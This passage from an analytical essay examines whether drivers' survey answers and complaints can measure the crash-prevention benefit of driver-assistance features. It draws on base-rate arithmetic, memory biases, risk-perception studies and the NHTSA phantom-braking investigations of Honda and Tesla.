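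A rough check suggests that many of the crashes that owners reported avoiding would not have happened even without the feature. If a feature halves front-to-rear crashes, which is about what PARTS found for AEB, one crash still happens for every crash it prevents. So if forward collision warning or AEB had spared 47% of cars at least one such crash, every 100 cars should also have had at least 47 front-to-rear crashes within the roughly five years that the oldest of those cars had been on the road. Front-to-rear crashes are nowhere near that common. The comparison is imperfect because owners may have counted minor bumps that would never have reached a police report, and "helped" is a weaker word than "prevented". Even so, in most of these incidents the driver would probably have braked in time or the other car would have moved.

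Drivers can be right that a safety feature prevented a crash and still overestimate its benefit. The trade publication ForConstructionPros reports on a survey in which nearly four in five drivers said blind spot detection had prevented them from hitting a vehicle in another lane, and a third said they turned their heads less often to check. A driver who has stopped looking may have needed the warning, but might have looked in a car without the system. In that case, the system prevented a crash that it had helped to make likely, so its net benefit was zero. ForConstructionPros warns that answers like these illustrate drivers' perceptions and may not accurately count the crashes prevented.

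For these reasons, neither the 57% nor the 40.7% of parking-assist owners who often felt unsafe is a measured effect. Both figures depend on a comparison with a drive that respondents have to imagine. Each question also covers only good or only bad experiences. Owners who describe how AEB saved them leave out the times it braked for nothing and startled the driver behind. Similarly, a report of a dangerous swerve doesn't include the drift out of lane that the system corrected the day before. A feature could produce many reports of both kinds whether it prevents many crashes or has no effect.

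### Question order, frequency words and memory

An earlier question can change the answer to a later one by bringing certain memories to mind. For example, someone who has just described a false alarm is likely to think of it when asked about trust. McDonald and colleagues put their sets of questions about different features in random order. This prevents one feature from always coming last, when people are tired, but it does not remove the influence of one question on the next. Researchers can measure that influence by giving half the sample the questions in the opposite order and comparing the answers. Le Page and colleagues randomized some of their questions to allow for order effects, but do not report such a comparison.

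The response scale causes a bigger problem. It had no option between "rarely" and "most of the time when I use the feature", so a driver who felt unsafe on three trips out of ten had to round up or down. The published percentages count only the top two answers, so they include this driver among those who often feel endangered only if the driver rounded up. If a fifth of owners were in this position, their choices could move the result by as much as 20 percentage points.

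The phrase "every time" is also unclear for a feature that is on for a whole journey. A driver would qualify whether they felt uneasy for one second of each hour-long trip or for the full hour.

Adding more answer options does not help if people cannot tell them apart. McDonald and colleagues asked owners how often they were comfortable texting, phoning or taking their eyes off the road with ACC on, and the choices included both "often" and "frequently". Four percent chose "often" and 1% chose "frequently", but it is unclear which group was more comfortable, so the report sensibly combines them. What people mean by a frequency word also depends on what they expect. A driver who expects the brakes to work every time might say that they fail "often" if they fail once a month, but would say that a friend who visits once a month comes "occasionally". Survey questions can avoid this problem by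 asking for a number, such as "On how many of your last ten trips with ACC on did you feel unsafe?"

The counts that drivers report depend on memory, which is prone to error. People forget uneventful trips sooner than alarming ones, so they may remember a feature for the one trip in 100 when it went wrong. They also tend to remember a striking event as more recent than it was, which survey researchers call telescoping, so a question about the past year can pick up events from the year before. Even a simple question that covers no set period can be hard to answer. In the survey by McDonald and colleagues, 9% of the ACC owners were not sure whether the system had ever confused them.

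Questions that include the word "ever" have another problem, which is that the share of people who say yes grows with time. Suppose that owners have a 15% chance each year of an incident that feels like a narrow escape. After one year, 15% of them have a story to tell. After four years the figure is

1 − 0.85⁴ ≈ 0.48

or 48%, although the feature is no better than it was. The Consumer Reports survey of 2019 covered model years 2015 to 2019, so it mixed owners with very different amounts of driving behind them. Drivers also differ in how they drive. Eichelberger and McCartt found that people aged 40 and younger were more likely than older drivers to have seen or heard a forward collision warning. Younger people may follow other cars more closely, drive more or simply remember the warnings better.

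Drivers can remember an event accurately but attribute it to the wrong feature. Many members told Consumer Reports that they were confused about how lane systems work and how systems with similar names differ.

Finally, some people agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them, or give the answer they think will make a good impression. Lijarcio and colleagues list both tendencies among the limitations of their study. The habit of agreeing raises the share who say they trust ACC when the statement is positive, and would raise the share who say it endangers them if the statement were negative.

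### Asking specialists instead

Transport specialists know more than most owners, but surveying them may not avoid these problems. *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports on a survey of more than 1,000 specialists in ten countries. The survey comes from *Safety in Motion*, a study by Economist Enterprise, a division of The Economist Group. Brembo, an Italian brake maker, paid for the study.

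Thirty percent of the specialists named misunderstanding or misuse of driver-assistance systems as the leading cause of safety problems. The 24% figure for distracting features inside the car comes from a separate question about how people interact with vehicles. Industrial Automation India's *Nine in ten people feel safe on the road* (2026), which carried the study's publicity, reports both figures in one sentence, but they do not show that specialists ranked misuse above distraction, because the specialists were not choosing between the two.

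The question about causes is a stated-risk question, even though the respondents were well informed. Some will have read crash investigations or tested sensors, and their views deserve more weight than a guess. But the sample included people from policy, infrastructure, manufacturing and technology, and a road planner may know little about ACC. Specialists who do work on these systems probably hear more about failures than successes, because investigators study crashes that happened and have no records of those that AEB prevented.

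The 30% is also hard to take literally. Many cars on the road are too old to have features such as ACC, so their drivers have had little opportunity to misuse them. The specialists may have been thinking about new cars or about which risks are growing. If so, their concern is reasonable, but the figure doesn't measure what causes crashes now.

Specialists can judge advertising more reliably than questions that require estimating crash rates, because they can compare an advertisement with a system's known limits. Of those surveyed, 65% thought advertising may overstate what the systems can do, and 62% thought it implies that drivers need to pay less attention.

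The study's main finding is a "trust gap" between the public and professionals. Nine in ten road users said they felt safe in their daily travel, but only 45% of professionals agreed. In Brazil, China and India, the figures were 94% for road users and 18% for professionals, and Economist Enterprise argues that public confidence there has outpaced actual safety. These countries average 16.2 road deaths per 100,000 people, about double the study average. That gives an individual roughly a 1 in 6,200 chance of dying on the road each year. Someone could reasonably call their own daily travel safe at those odds, even if a specialist thinking about the whole country reasonably considers the same death rate terrible.

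Published accounts differ on what the professionals were rating. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore writes that only four in ten of them feel safe on the roads, which would be a judgment about their own travel. The publicity presents them as assessing the safety of the public. If road users were thinking about their own trips and professionals about everyone's, their ratings could differ even if both groups knew the same facts.

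## What a driver's own experience can reveal about crash risk

Even a driver who remembers every trip and answers every question honestly may have almost no evidence about whether a feature prevents crashes. To form an opinion about its safety, the driver has to notice when the system acts or fails to act, interpret what happened, remember it and decide what it means for future trips. The driver loses information at each step, mostly evidence that the feature helped.

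Tom, a hypothetical driver, owns a car with automatic emergency braking (AEB). The car brakes hard on a clear road because its radar has misidentified a metal sign as a stopped vehicle. Tom inevitably notices, and he can see from the empty road that the braking was a mistake. He remembers it because it frightened him, and he concludes that the car brakes for no reason.

On Thursday a van stops in front of Tom while he is looking at the navigation screen. His car brakes, and he looks up to find the van a few feet away. Either AEB prevented a crash, or he was about to look up and would have stopped in time. He can't find out which. The gap between the car and the van makes the second explanation tempting, and the earlier a system brakes, the larger the gap and the less necessary the braking seems.

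The following week the camera fails to detect a truck in low sun. Tom is already braking, so he never learns that the system missed it.

| | Tom would have crashed without the feature | Tom would not have crashed |
|---|---|---|
| The feature acts | A prevented crash, which looks like a close call | An unneeded warning, tug or stop, often obvious at once |
| The feature does not act | A crash | An ordinary mile |

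Tom can confidently recognize a crash or an obviously unneeded stop, and both count against the feature. He cannot tell a prevented crash from a close call that would have ended without a crash anyway. This can make drivers too negative, but the owners in the Consumer Reports survey probably made the opposite mistake and counted many close calls as prevented crashes. The same event can support either opinion, depending on what the driver already thinks of the car.

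A driver's experience with a feature in one place may also be a poor guide to how well it works in another. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) analyzed 495,253 crashes in which a car hit the vehicle ahead, and found that cars with AEB made up a larger share than usual of the crashes on curves and wintry surfaces. The partnership treats this as a reason to investigate further, since it does not prove that AEB works less well there. If AEB does work less well in those conditions, a driver could learn little about how it performs on an icy bend from ten good years on dry, straight roads.

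### One prevented crash in 333 years

A feature can be very effective and still almost never prevent a crash for any particular driver. The calculation needs four assumptions:

- The driver covers 12,000 miles a year.
- Without the feature, drivers hit the vehicle ahead 0.5 times per million miles, counting only crashes that the police record.
- The feature halves that rate, which is close to the usual estimate for AEB.
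- Once a year, the feature brakes or steers sharply for no good reason. This number is invented.

Without the feature, the driver would have

12,000 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.006 such crashes a year

or one every 167 years. Halving the rate prevents 0.003 crashes a year. That is one for every 4 million miles, or one every 333 years of driving. The unwarranted interventions therefore outnumber the prevented crashes by 333 to 1.

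The crash rate of 0.5 is a round number, but the evidence supports it fairly well. Cicchino found that Nissan Rogues without AEB hit the vehicle ahead 15.9 times per 100 million miles on limited-access roads and 18.1 times on other roads with speed limits of up to 35 mph. Both rates are based on all the miles the cars drove, so they add up to 0.34 crashes per million miles. The true total must be higher because this sum leaves out faster roads with ordinary intersections.

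An older estimate is above 0.5 crashes per million miles. *SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology (Task 9)* (Smith and Zhang, 2004), a review of research on collision warnings for a US government program, cites a 1992 estimate that a vehicle had a 9% chance of striking another in a police-reported rear-end crash during its life, which averaged 11.5 years. At 12,000 miles a year, that is about 0.65 per million miles. At these two rates instead of 0.5, a feature that halves the crashes would prevent one every 490 or 256 years.

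The rate cannot be high enough to undermine the argument. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023* reports 6,138,359 police-reported crashes of all kinds and about 3.25 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 crashes per million miles. Even if all of them had been cars hitting the vehicle ahead, halving them would prevent one crash per driver every 88 years. The number of unwarranted interventions is less certain, but even one every ten years would outnumber prevented crashes by 33 to 1.

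These ratios compare the number of events, not their severity. A crash can kill someone, while most unneeded braking causes only a fright, so a feature can be well worth having even if nearly everything its owners notice about it is bad. In one year, 333 owners would each experience one instance of unneeded braking, and one of them would also avoid a crash, perhaps without knowing it.

### Perfect memory would not be enough

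Asking many drivers helps only a little, because even a group of several hundred would rarely hit the vehicle ahead. In the 2020 survey by Le Page and colleagues, 293 people reported having adaptive cruise control (ACC). A group that size would drive about 3.5 million miles a year. At 0.5 crashes per million miles, the group would hit the vehicle ahead an average of about 1.8 times a year. A feature that halved such crashes would reduce that to about 0.9.

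The actual number would vary by chance. If crashes happen independently and at a steady average rate, the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, gives the probability of each result:

| Crashes among 293 drivers in a year | Without the feature | With the feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 42% |
| One | 30% | 36% |
| Two | 27% | 16% |
| Three or more | 26% | 6% |

A researcher would learn almost nothing from a survey that found one crash, because that result is nearly as likely without the feature as with it. Comparing two groups would not solve the problem. If 293 drivers had the feature and another 293 did not, the group with the feature would still have a 42% chance of having at least as many crashes as the other. This assumes that every driver remembers and truthfully reports every crash, and that both groups drive the same way on the same roads.

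The survey did not ask about crashes. If it had, drivers could also have reported minor bumps that the police never record, which would have raised the counts and made the comparison more informative.

### Why an accurate detector can give mostly false warnings

Drivers often judge a warning system by the share of its warnings that turn out to be needed, but that share depends as much on how rare emergencies are as on how good the detector is. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) pointed out that the probability of a collision after an alarm can be low even for a sensitive system with few false alarms.

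Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has been observed, shows why. Imagine a detector that assesses every occasion on which a car closes in on the vehicle ahead. One in 1,000 of these occasions is a real emergency. The detector gives a warning in 99% of emergencies and in only 1% of harmless cases. The probability that a warning is real is then

(0.99 × 0.001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

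or 9%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100,000 occasions, 100 are emergencies and the detector warns of 99 of them. The other 99,900 are harmless, but 1% of them also produce a warning, which adds 999 false ones. The driver hears 1,098 warnings, of which 91% are false, from a detector that is right 99% of the time. For even half of the warnings to be real, the detector could give a false one in only about 1 in 1,000 harmless cases.

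Early forward collision warning systems were much further from that balance. Smith and Zhang report preliminary results from a US field test in which the first 15 drivers received about 4 alerts per 100 miles. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would hear 480 alerts a year and have, on average, 0.006 rear-end crashes as the striking driver, or 80,000 alerts for each crash. Near-misses deserve an alert too, but Smith and Zhang concluded that nuisance alerts would still outnumber appropriate ones by several orders of magnitude. That technology is more than 20 years old, but even a system that met the guideline they cite, less than one nuisance alert a week, could give thousands of nuisance alerts for every crash that would otherwise happen.

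The same project shows that drivers' impressions don't always track the number of alerts. When drivers took the cars home for a week before the main test, the alert rate was high, at about 9.8 per 100 miles. Yet the first four drivers rated false alerts as fairly infrequent, averaging 5.3 on a scale where 7 meant "infrequently". In the longer field test, the rate was less than half as high, but drivers tended to consider the warning system unreliable. Smith and Zhang suggest that the novelty had worn off. The samples were tiny, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a decline in drivers' ratings does not prove that a system has become worse.

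Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, also separates "false" warnings caused by sensor errors from those caused by real hazards that disappear before they cause harm. For example, when the car ahead slows to turn into a driveway, a detector may correctly calculate that the gap is closing fast. A driver who has seen the turn signal and knows that the road will soon be clear finds the warning pointless, but a distracted driver might be glad of it.

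Designers cannot remove these unneeded warnings without giving drivers less time to respond. An earlier warning leaves the driver more time, but as Jones explains, it also gives the situation more time to resolve itself. A later warning is more often justified but less often useful. Whether ten false warnings are acceptable for one real one depends on their effects. A quiet beep does little harm unless it teaches the driver to ignore the next one, while hard braking in traffic could cause a crash.

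### Learning about rare events from experience

People who learn about a risk from experience tend to give rare events too little weight in their decisions. *The description–experience gap in risky choice* (Hertwig and Erev, 2009) reviews experiments in which people chose between two buttons on a screen, each with its own hidden payoffs. In one version, they could try both buttons as often as they liked before making a single choice for real money. In others, every press counted, and they saw what they had won and sometimes also what the other button would have paid. A comparison group read the payoffs and their probabilities instead.

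People who read the probabilities chose as if rare outcomes mattered more than they did, while people who learned by pressing the buttons chose as if rare outcomes mattered less. In the studies that let people explore first, the typical person pressed the buttons only 11 to 19 times before deciding. Someone who presses one button 15 times has a 46% chance of never seeing an outcome that has a 5% probability on each press.

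Researchers disagree about whether such small samples explain the whole effect. Those who think they do suggest that people may even give too much weight to the rare outcomes they see, as readers of descriptions do, but see too few of them for this to make up the difference. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that more than sampling error is involved. Hertwig and Erev note that rare events still had too little influence after people had seen the results of both buttons for 100 rounds, which small samples cannot explain.

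The dispute makes little practical difference for crashes because each driver has so few of them. Under the earlier assumptions, a person who drove for 50 years without AEB would have a 74% chance of never hitting the vehicle ahead hard enough for the police to record it, so most people have no such crash to give too much or too little weight.

A warning system resembles one of these gambles because it causes a little annoyance on many trips and, very rarely, prevents something terrible. In the experiments, people who learned from experience tended to avoid options whose good outcome was rare, so drivers who learn this way might also switch off a warning worth keeping. Hertwig and Erev give a similar example from Israel, where many drivers paid for a car radio with a detachable front panel to deter thieves. Many stopped removing the panel within a year because nothing much had happened.

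The same tendency can make drivers trust a system too much. Looking away from the road while partial automation is on almost always brings a small benefit, but very occasionally it leads to disaster. In the laboratory, people chose the risky option when its good outcome was common and its bad outcome was rare. In *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, Erev describes most people who learn from feedback as behaving as if they believed that "it won't happen to me". A long record without problems could therefore lead one driver to dismiss a useful warning and another to rely too much on a system that sometimes fails.

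Real driving also gives people less information than most of these experiments did. Drivers see what happened with the feature on, but not how the same trip would have gone with it off. If one bad experience makes them switch it off for good, they stop learning about it. Hertwig and Erev call this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one. In the experiments, people took fewer risks when they saw only the results of the button they pressed.

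The few drivers who do experience a rare event may instead give it too much weight. Hertwig and Erev observe that such events, when they happen, often affect people more than their probability justifies. A survey could therefore combine many owners who give too little weight to a danger they have never experienced with a few who have experienced it and give it too much.

These findings suggest another explanation for a result in the previous section. Brell and colleagues found that Germans with more experience of driver assistance saw less risk in connected and autonomous cars. People without that experience had to rely on descriptions, which tend to make rare disasters seem more important, while experienced users had mostly seen nothing go wrong. The two groups could differ in this way even if neither judged the danger accurately. This explanation is only a possibility, because choosing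 between buttons for small sums is very different from driving a car and nobody has tested the idea on those respondents.

### How well drivers' ratings match the risk of a road

Researchers have asked drivers to rate stretches of road and compared the answers with separate estimates of danger. None of these studies involved assistance systems, but they test whether people can feel how likely a crash is.

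The most detailed study comes from New Zealand. In *What's the Risk?*, Charlton, Starkey and colleagues (2014) sat 69 drivers in a real car facing a large screen and showed them 28 minutes of video filmed on rural roads. The drivers turned a thumbwheel on the steering wheel to show how safe or unsafe they felt at each moment. The researchers then compared the average ratings at 77 places with each road's official protection score, which estimates risk from 13 aspects of its design, such as lane width and the severity of roadside hazards.

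Across all 77 places, the drivers' ratings had almost no correlation with the risk scores (0.08, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Without the 20 intersections, the correlation rose to 0.77, because the scoring system gave intersections the highest risks while the drivers rated them as fairly safe.

Away from intersections, drivers overrated the risk at some sharp curves, narrow lanes and wire rope barriers, and underrated it at every place with a narrow shoulder, a ditch or a pole close to the road. In a second experiment, the researchers tracked the eyes of ten people watching the videos. On average, the viewers did not look at the roadside poles as they passed, although they did look at a sign warning of a curve. Fourteen other people drove some of the same roads, and their ratings closely matched those from the video, with a correlation of 0.79.

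Charlton and colleagues suggest that people partly confuse danger with difficulty. A curve feels risky because drivers have to steer carefully. Drivers don't have to do anything about a pole unless the car leaves the road, and driving straight through an intersection is easy unless someone else makes a mistake. Driver assistance could cause the same confusion, because a harmless tug on the wheel briefly makes driving harder, while a hidden weakness in a sensor does not.

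Drivers also gave nearly the same ratings when they saw the same photo three times, or the same stretch of road in two different clips. A survey can therefore get consistent answers about how safe something feels and still be wrong about the danger. The correlations are based on ratings averaged over many people, which cancels out individual quirks, so one person's ratings would probably match the scores less well.

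The reliability of the 0.08 figure depends on the official scores, which are calculated from road design, not crash counts. If the formula exaggerates the danger of intersections, the drivers were less wrong than they appear. A related New Zealand study by the engineering consultancy Beca (2014) also found that drivers often missed roadside hazards, but concluded that they did seem to recognize the risk at intersections. The finding about poles and ditches is therefore more reliable than the one about intersections.

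An older British study did use crash records. As Charlton and colleagues describe it, Watts and Quimby (1980) had 60 drivers rate how dangerous places felt along a 16-mile rural route, then compared the ratings with a risk calculated from past crashes and the drivers' speeds. The correlation was 0.37. The five places that felt most dangerous had no recorded crashes.

The drivers may have been right about those five places. Watts and Quimby suggested that people may have crashed less there because the danger was obvious and they took more care. The same could happen with driver assistance. An owner who distrusts lane keeping may watch the road closely and never crash, while one who feels safe may look at a phone. The nervous owner could be right that the system is unreliable, even with no crashes on record.

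Feelings of danger also depend on who is in control. *Drivers' perceptions of risk on rural New Zealand roads* compares risk ratings of the same roads from drivers, passengers and people who watched a video. The drivers rated the risk significantly lower than the other two groups did. Starkey and Charlton (2020) likewise report in *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads* that drivers gave the lowest ratings and observers the highest, and they conclude that control plays a significant part in how people judge risk.

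A car that takes over the steering could feel more dangerous simply because it makes its driver more like a passenger. That might explain some of the unease about parking assist, at least among owners whose cars park themselves. A researcher could test this by having people ride in the same car on the same route, telling some that a hidden human driver was steering and others that a computer was.

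### Could near-misses stand in for crashes?

Defenders of drivers' reports can answer that people can learn about danger without crashing. Near-misses are far more common than crashes, and a driver whose car often comes too close to the vehicle ahead has good reason to feel uneasy. This is a serious reply because the larger number of near-misses would solve the main problem with the group of 293 owners.

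Suppose, using an invented ratio, that there are 100 near-misses for every crash, and that a feature halves both crashes and near-misses. Then 293 drivers would have about 180 near-misses a year without the feature and about 90 with it, a gap that chance is very unlikely to produce. Drivers soon forget most near-misses, so suppose they report only one in five. The counts would fall to 36 and 18, which is still a larger difference than chance would usually produce.

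The comparison fails once drivers include events that only felt dangerous. If each car with the feature also brakes or steers sharply for no reason once a year, and drivers remember one in five of those events too, the totals change:

| Events that 293 drivers report in a year | Without the feature | With the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Real near-misses | 36 | 18 |
| Unwarranted interventions | 0 | 59 |
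| All alarming events | 36 | 77 |

A feature that halved the real danger would seem to drivers to have doubled it. Drivers may also remember the system's interventions better than their near-misses, because automatic braking surprises them more than their own late braking, which would make the feature seem even more dangerous.

Drivers' unease would work as a measure of crash risk only if near-misses rose and fell with crashes, which naturalistic driving studies could test. Drivers would also have to notice their near-misses, even when looking away, and distinguish them from harmless interventions. They would have to remember near-misses equally well with and without the feature, and compare similar amounts of driving on similar roads. Writing down each event right after a trip would reduce forgetting, but it would not capture near-misses the driver never noticed.

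Some kinds of danger meet these conditions better than others. Drivers can probably tell when adaptive cruise control repeatedly approaches stopped traffic too fast, since they see the traffic and have to brake themselves. They are much less likely to know how often a blind spot sensor has missed a car that they also failed to see.

The 2020 survey could not have met the conditions even for obvious dangers, because it had no question about how often owners had felt unsafe without the feature. An owner who had one near-miss a month with ACC and two a month without it could report only the near-misses with ACC.

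## What drivers' reports show well: faults, switching off and misunderstanding

Drivers are often the first to discover that a feature malfunctions, though they are poor judges of how many crashes it prevents. An owner whose car brakes hard on an empty road can tell that something went wrong without a comparison group. Drivers also decide whether to leave a feature on, and researchers can test whether they know how it works.

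### How a good average can hide a fault

A feature can prevent many crashes and still cause a few. Suppose a million cars have automatic emergency braking (AEB). Under the earlier calculation's assumptions, they would hit the vehicle ahead 6,000 times a year without it and 3,000 times with it. Now suppose a software fault makes some of them brake for no reason, causing 50 extra crashes a year. The total becomes 3,050, and the reduction falls from 50% to 49.2%.

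A crash study would be very unlikely to detect that difference, especially if it combined the faulty model with dozens of others. It might not count the 50 crashes at all, because studies of AEB usually count crashes in which the equipped car hit the vehicle ahead. If a car stops for no reason and is in a crash, it was likely hit from behind.

Complaints can expose such a fault because they describe specific events in specific cars. *'Dangerous', 'annoying' and 'absolutely hopeless'* collects readers' emails to the British consumer organization Which?. In one, a Kia Ceed owner reports that AEB activated on tight bends when a pedestrian was on the sidewalk outside the bend. An engineer could quickly test for that on a track. The emails cannot show how common the problem is, because Which? had asked for feedback and people with a grievance are more likely to write.

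In the United States, owners can complain to NHTSA, which looks for patterns. In 2022, it opened an investigation into 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs based on 278 complaints that the cars had braked with nothing in their path (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2022). Six alleged a collision. By April 2024, NHTSA had 1,294 complaints, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. Reports from Honda and other sources brought the totals to 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents.

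NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can demand a recall, and widened it to about 3 million vehicles. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, reported 2,876 consumer complaints at that point, but this is probably the total from all sources.

Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limits. Many owners said dealers could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. A class action on behalf of more than 100,000 drivers went to trial in March 2026, and Honda's lawyer argued that the system was not "perfect" but not defective either, according to Law360's *Kathleen A. Cadena et al v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc.* The jury rejected the contract claims and deadlocked on a California consumer-protection claim, according to Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect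 class action* (2026).

Less than four months later, Honda told its dealers that "software programming issues" could cause unexpected deceleration in certain 2018–2020 Accords and 2017–2019 CR-Vs. The memo, *Product Update* (Blank, 2026), announced new software for the braking system. The cars did have a fault, and owners had been describing its symptoms for years. The memo does not say how many of the complaints the fault explains, and some owners may well have misunderstood their cars. Honda called the remedy a product update, and NHTSA appears not to have demanded a recall or closed its investigation.

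### The Tesla case from first complaints to closure

NHTSA has completed a similar investigation of Tesla. In November 2021, it noticed a growing number of complaints that Model 3 and Model Y cars were slowing suddenly on open highways, which owners called phantom braking. The closing report, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), counts 99 complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 by February 16, 2022, when the investigation began. The opening notice, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), gives 354 for the same date. The agency doesn't explain the difference, but it may have decided later that some complaints were about something else.

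The Tesla problem resembled Honda's but involved a different system. The Teslas slowed only while adaptive cruise control (ACC) or one of Tesla's partial automation systems was on. AEB worked separately and gave visible and audible warnings when it intervened.

In the complaints, a car at highway speed typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The braking force could range from about 0.15 g, which is ordinary gentle braking, if the car lost 10 mph in three seconds, to about 0.9 g, nearly the hardest a car can brake, if it lost 20 mph in one second.

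Tesla's own records showed some behavior consistent with a change in mid-2021, when the company stopped using radar and began to rely on cameras alone. A survey finding that 30% of owners felt unsafe with ACC could not have led investigators to suspect a sensor change.

Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. NHTSA asked the company for data that May and again in July 2024. The case eventually covered 695,000 cars and 25,900 reports, including 1,182 complaints to NHTSA. Investigators identified no collisions. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

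On June 29, 2026, NHTSA closed the case without requiring Tesla to do anything, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists.

The owners' reports were much better evidence of the fault than of the danger it posed. Their cars were braking for no visible reason, as they said. Many owners were presumably afraid of being hit from behind, and that fear was reasonable, but the investigation found no case in which it happened.

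It is also hard to tell how much the software updates helped. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tesla ‘phantom braking’ issue is focus of federal safety probe* (2022) reports that owners sent NHTSA hundreds of complaints in one month after a Washington Post article about the problem. NHTSA also noted that complaints rose around news coverage, a recall and the opening of its own investigation. The updates arrived just as this publicity peaked, so complaints would probably have fallen afterwards even if the updates had done nothing. Fading publicity alone would not easily explain a drop to three complaints in half a year, but owners may also have become used to the braking or stopped using ACC.

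### Why complaints cannot give a rate

NHTSA has a second Honda investigation, into the Insight and Passport, which it upgraded in January 2025. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) gives the figures for that case. The three cases show how loosely the number of complaints is connected to the amount of harm:

| | Honda Accord and CR-V | Honda Insight and Passport | Tesla Model 3 and Model Y |
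|---|---|---|---|
| System | AEB | AEB | ACC and partial automation |
| Date of count | April 2024 | January 2025 | June 2026 |
| Vehicles | About 3 million | 295,125 | 695,000 |
| Complaints to NHTSA | 1,294 | 106 | 1,182 |
| Complaints per 10,000 vehicles | 4.3 | 3.6 | 17 |
| Complaints alleging a crash | 31 | 3 | 0 |

Tesla owners complained about four times as often per car as Honda Accord and CR-V owners, but none of their complaints alleged a crash. If they had alleged crashes as often as the Honda owners did, there would have been about 28 such complaints. Chance cannot plausibly explain that difference. Either the Teslas' braking was less dangerous, or the publicity led many owners to report mild incidents.

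The failure rate is the number of unwarranted interventions divided by the miles driven with the system on, and complaints supply neither number. Most drivers who experience one unexplained stop never write to a regulator, and nobody knows what fraction do. Honda knew of about 4 times as many reports on the Insight and Passport as owners had sent to NHTSA, while for Tesla the ratio was about 22. Part of this difference may come from what each company counted as a report, but the ratios vary too much to estimate the true total by multiplying complaints by a standard factor.

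One car can also be the subject of several reports. NHTSA's Tesla file lists 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers beside the 25,900 reports. If those identification numbers cover all the reports, each affected car had an average of about seven. The share of cars with a reported problem would then be 0.5%, while dividing reports by cars gives 3.7%.

Investigators also cannot take every report at face value. The driver may have missed a real hazard, or may blame AEB for braking that ACC commanded. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA24002-01* (2024), a letter to Honda, shows what information investigators need to assess such reports. The agency asked how many cars of each model and year Honda had built. For each incident, it asked for the car's stored braking data, including the speed before and after, how hard and how long the car braked, and which system commanded the braking. It also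 asked for the system's false positive rate, meaning how often it reacts to a hazard that isn't there. American Honda supplied much of its answer in files marked confidential, so outsiders cannot use them to calculate a failure rate.

Even an exact failure rate would not show the net effect on crashes, because owners cannot report the crashes that AEB prevented. If AEB on the 3 million Hondas prevents 0.003 crashes per car per year, the rate assumed earlier, it prevents about 9,000 a year. The 47 alleged crashes happened over several years. Even if unwarranted braking caused 20 times as many, or 940, AEB would still have prevented far more crashes than it caused. This estimate is rough, and the 9,000 figure comes from crash data, not complaints.

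Regulators have good reason to investigate a fault even in a feature that saves lives overall. If new software can stop the unwarranted braking without weakening the system in real emergencies, owners can have the benefit without the 47 crashes. But the fault isn't evidence that the cars would be safer without AEB.

### How many drivers switch features off

Unwarranted braking can also reduce safety without causing a crash, if it leads drivers to switch the feature off. In three surveys, the share of drivers who said they switch it off ranged from 20% to 60%.

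The British figure comes from Which?'s *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend*. The polling company Deltapoll surveyed 1,561 UK car owners in January 2025 and weighted the answers to represent UK adults. 54% of the owners said they switched off at least one of five features at least some of the time. Among users of each feature, the share was 46% for speed assist (which warns about or enforces the speed limit), 42% for lane keeping, 34% for emergency braking, 32% for drowsiness monitoring and 30% for blind spot monitoring.

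Most people who disabled speed assist felt they didn't need it, while half of those who disabled lane keeping found it dangerous, annoying or distracting. These reasons are worth separating because an annoying beep needs a different fix from a dangerous tug on the wheel.

The 54% is surprisingly low compared with the figures for single features. If every driver had all five features and decided about each one independently, about 90% would switch off at least one. Many drivers probably lack some of the features, and the same people probably tend to switch off several. Careless respondents who tick "yes" to everything would also produce this pattern, and Which? does not report how it screened for them.

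The two Australian surveys differ much more. Collision Repair Mag's *Safety Switch* reports that 20% of more than 500 drivers had turned features off in a Monash University study for the insurer AAMI. *Why 60% of Aussies hate this crucial car feature*, a 2026 article from the motoring site Drive, reports a figure of 60% from a survey of 2,000 drivers by another insurer, IAG.

| | Which? | Monash for AAMI | IAG |
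|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,561 UK car owners | Over 500 Australian drivers | 2,000 Australian drivers |
| Year | 2025 | 2025 | Reported in 2026 |
| Share switching off | 54% | 20% | 60% |
| Reported behavior | Turn off at least one of five features, at least some of the time | Have turned off features | Turn off driver-assistance features |

If both samples were random, sampling error would be about 4 percentage points for the Monash figure and 2 for IAG's, too little to explain the difference. Switching off is also unlikely to have tripled among Australians in about a year. The surveys must have counted different people or different behavior.

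Different denominators might explain the conflict between the two figures. If 20% of all drivers had switched something off, but only a third of all drivers had a car with these features, the share among drivers with equipped cars would be 60%, and the figures would agree. Collision Repair Mag describes the 20% as a share of all respondents. However, *Driver assist technology saves lives* (Haghani, Vij and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a share of motorists whose cars have the features. If that is right, the denominator doesn't explain the gap, which could be even wider because IAG's 60% seems to be a share of everyone it polled.

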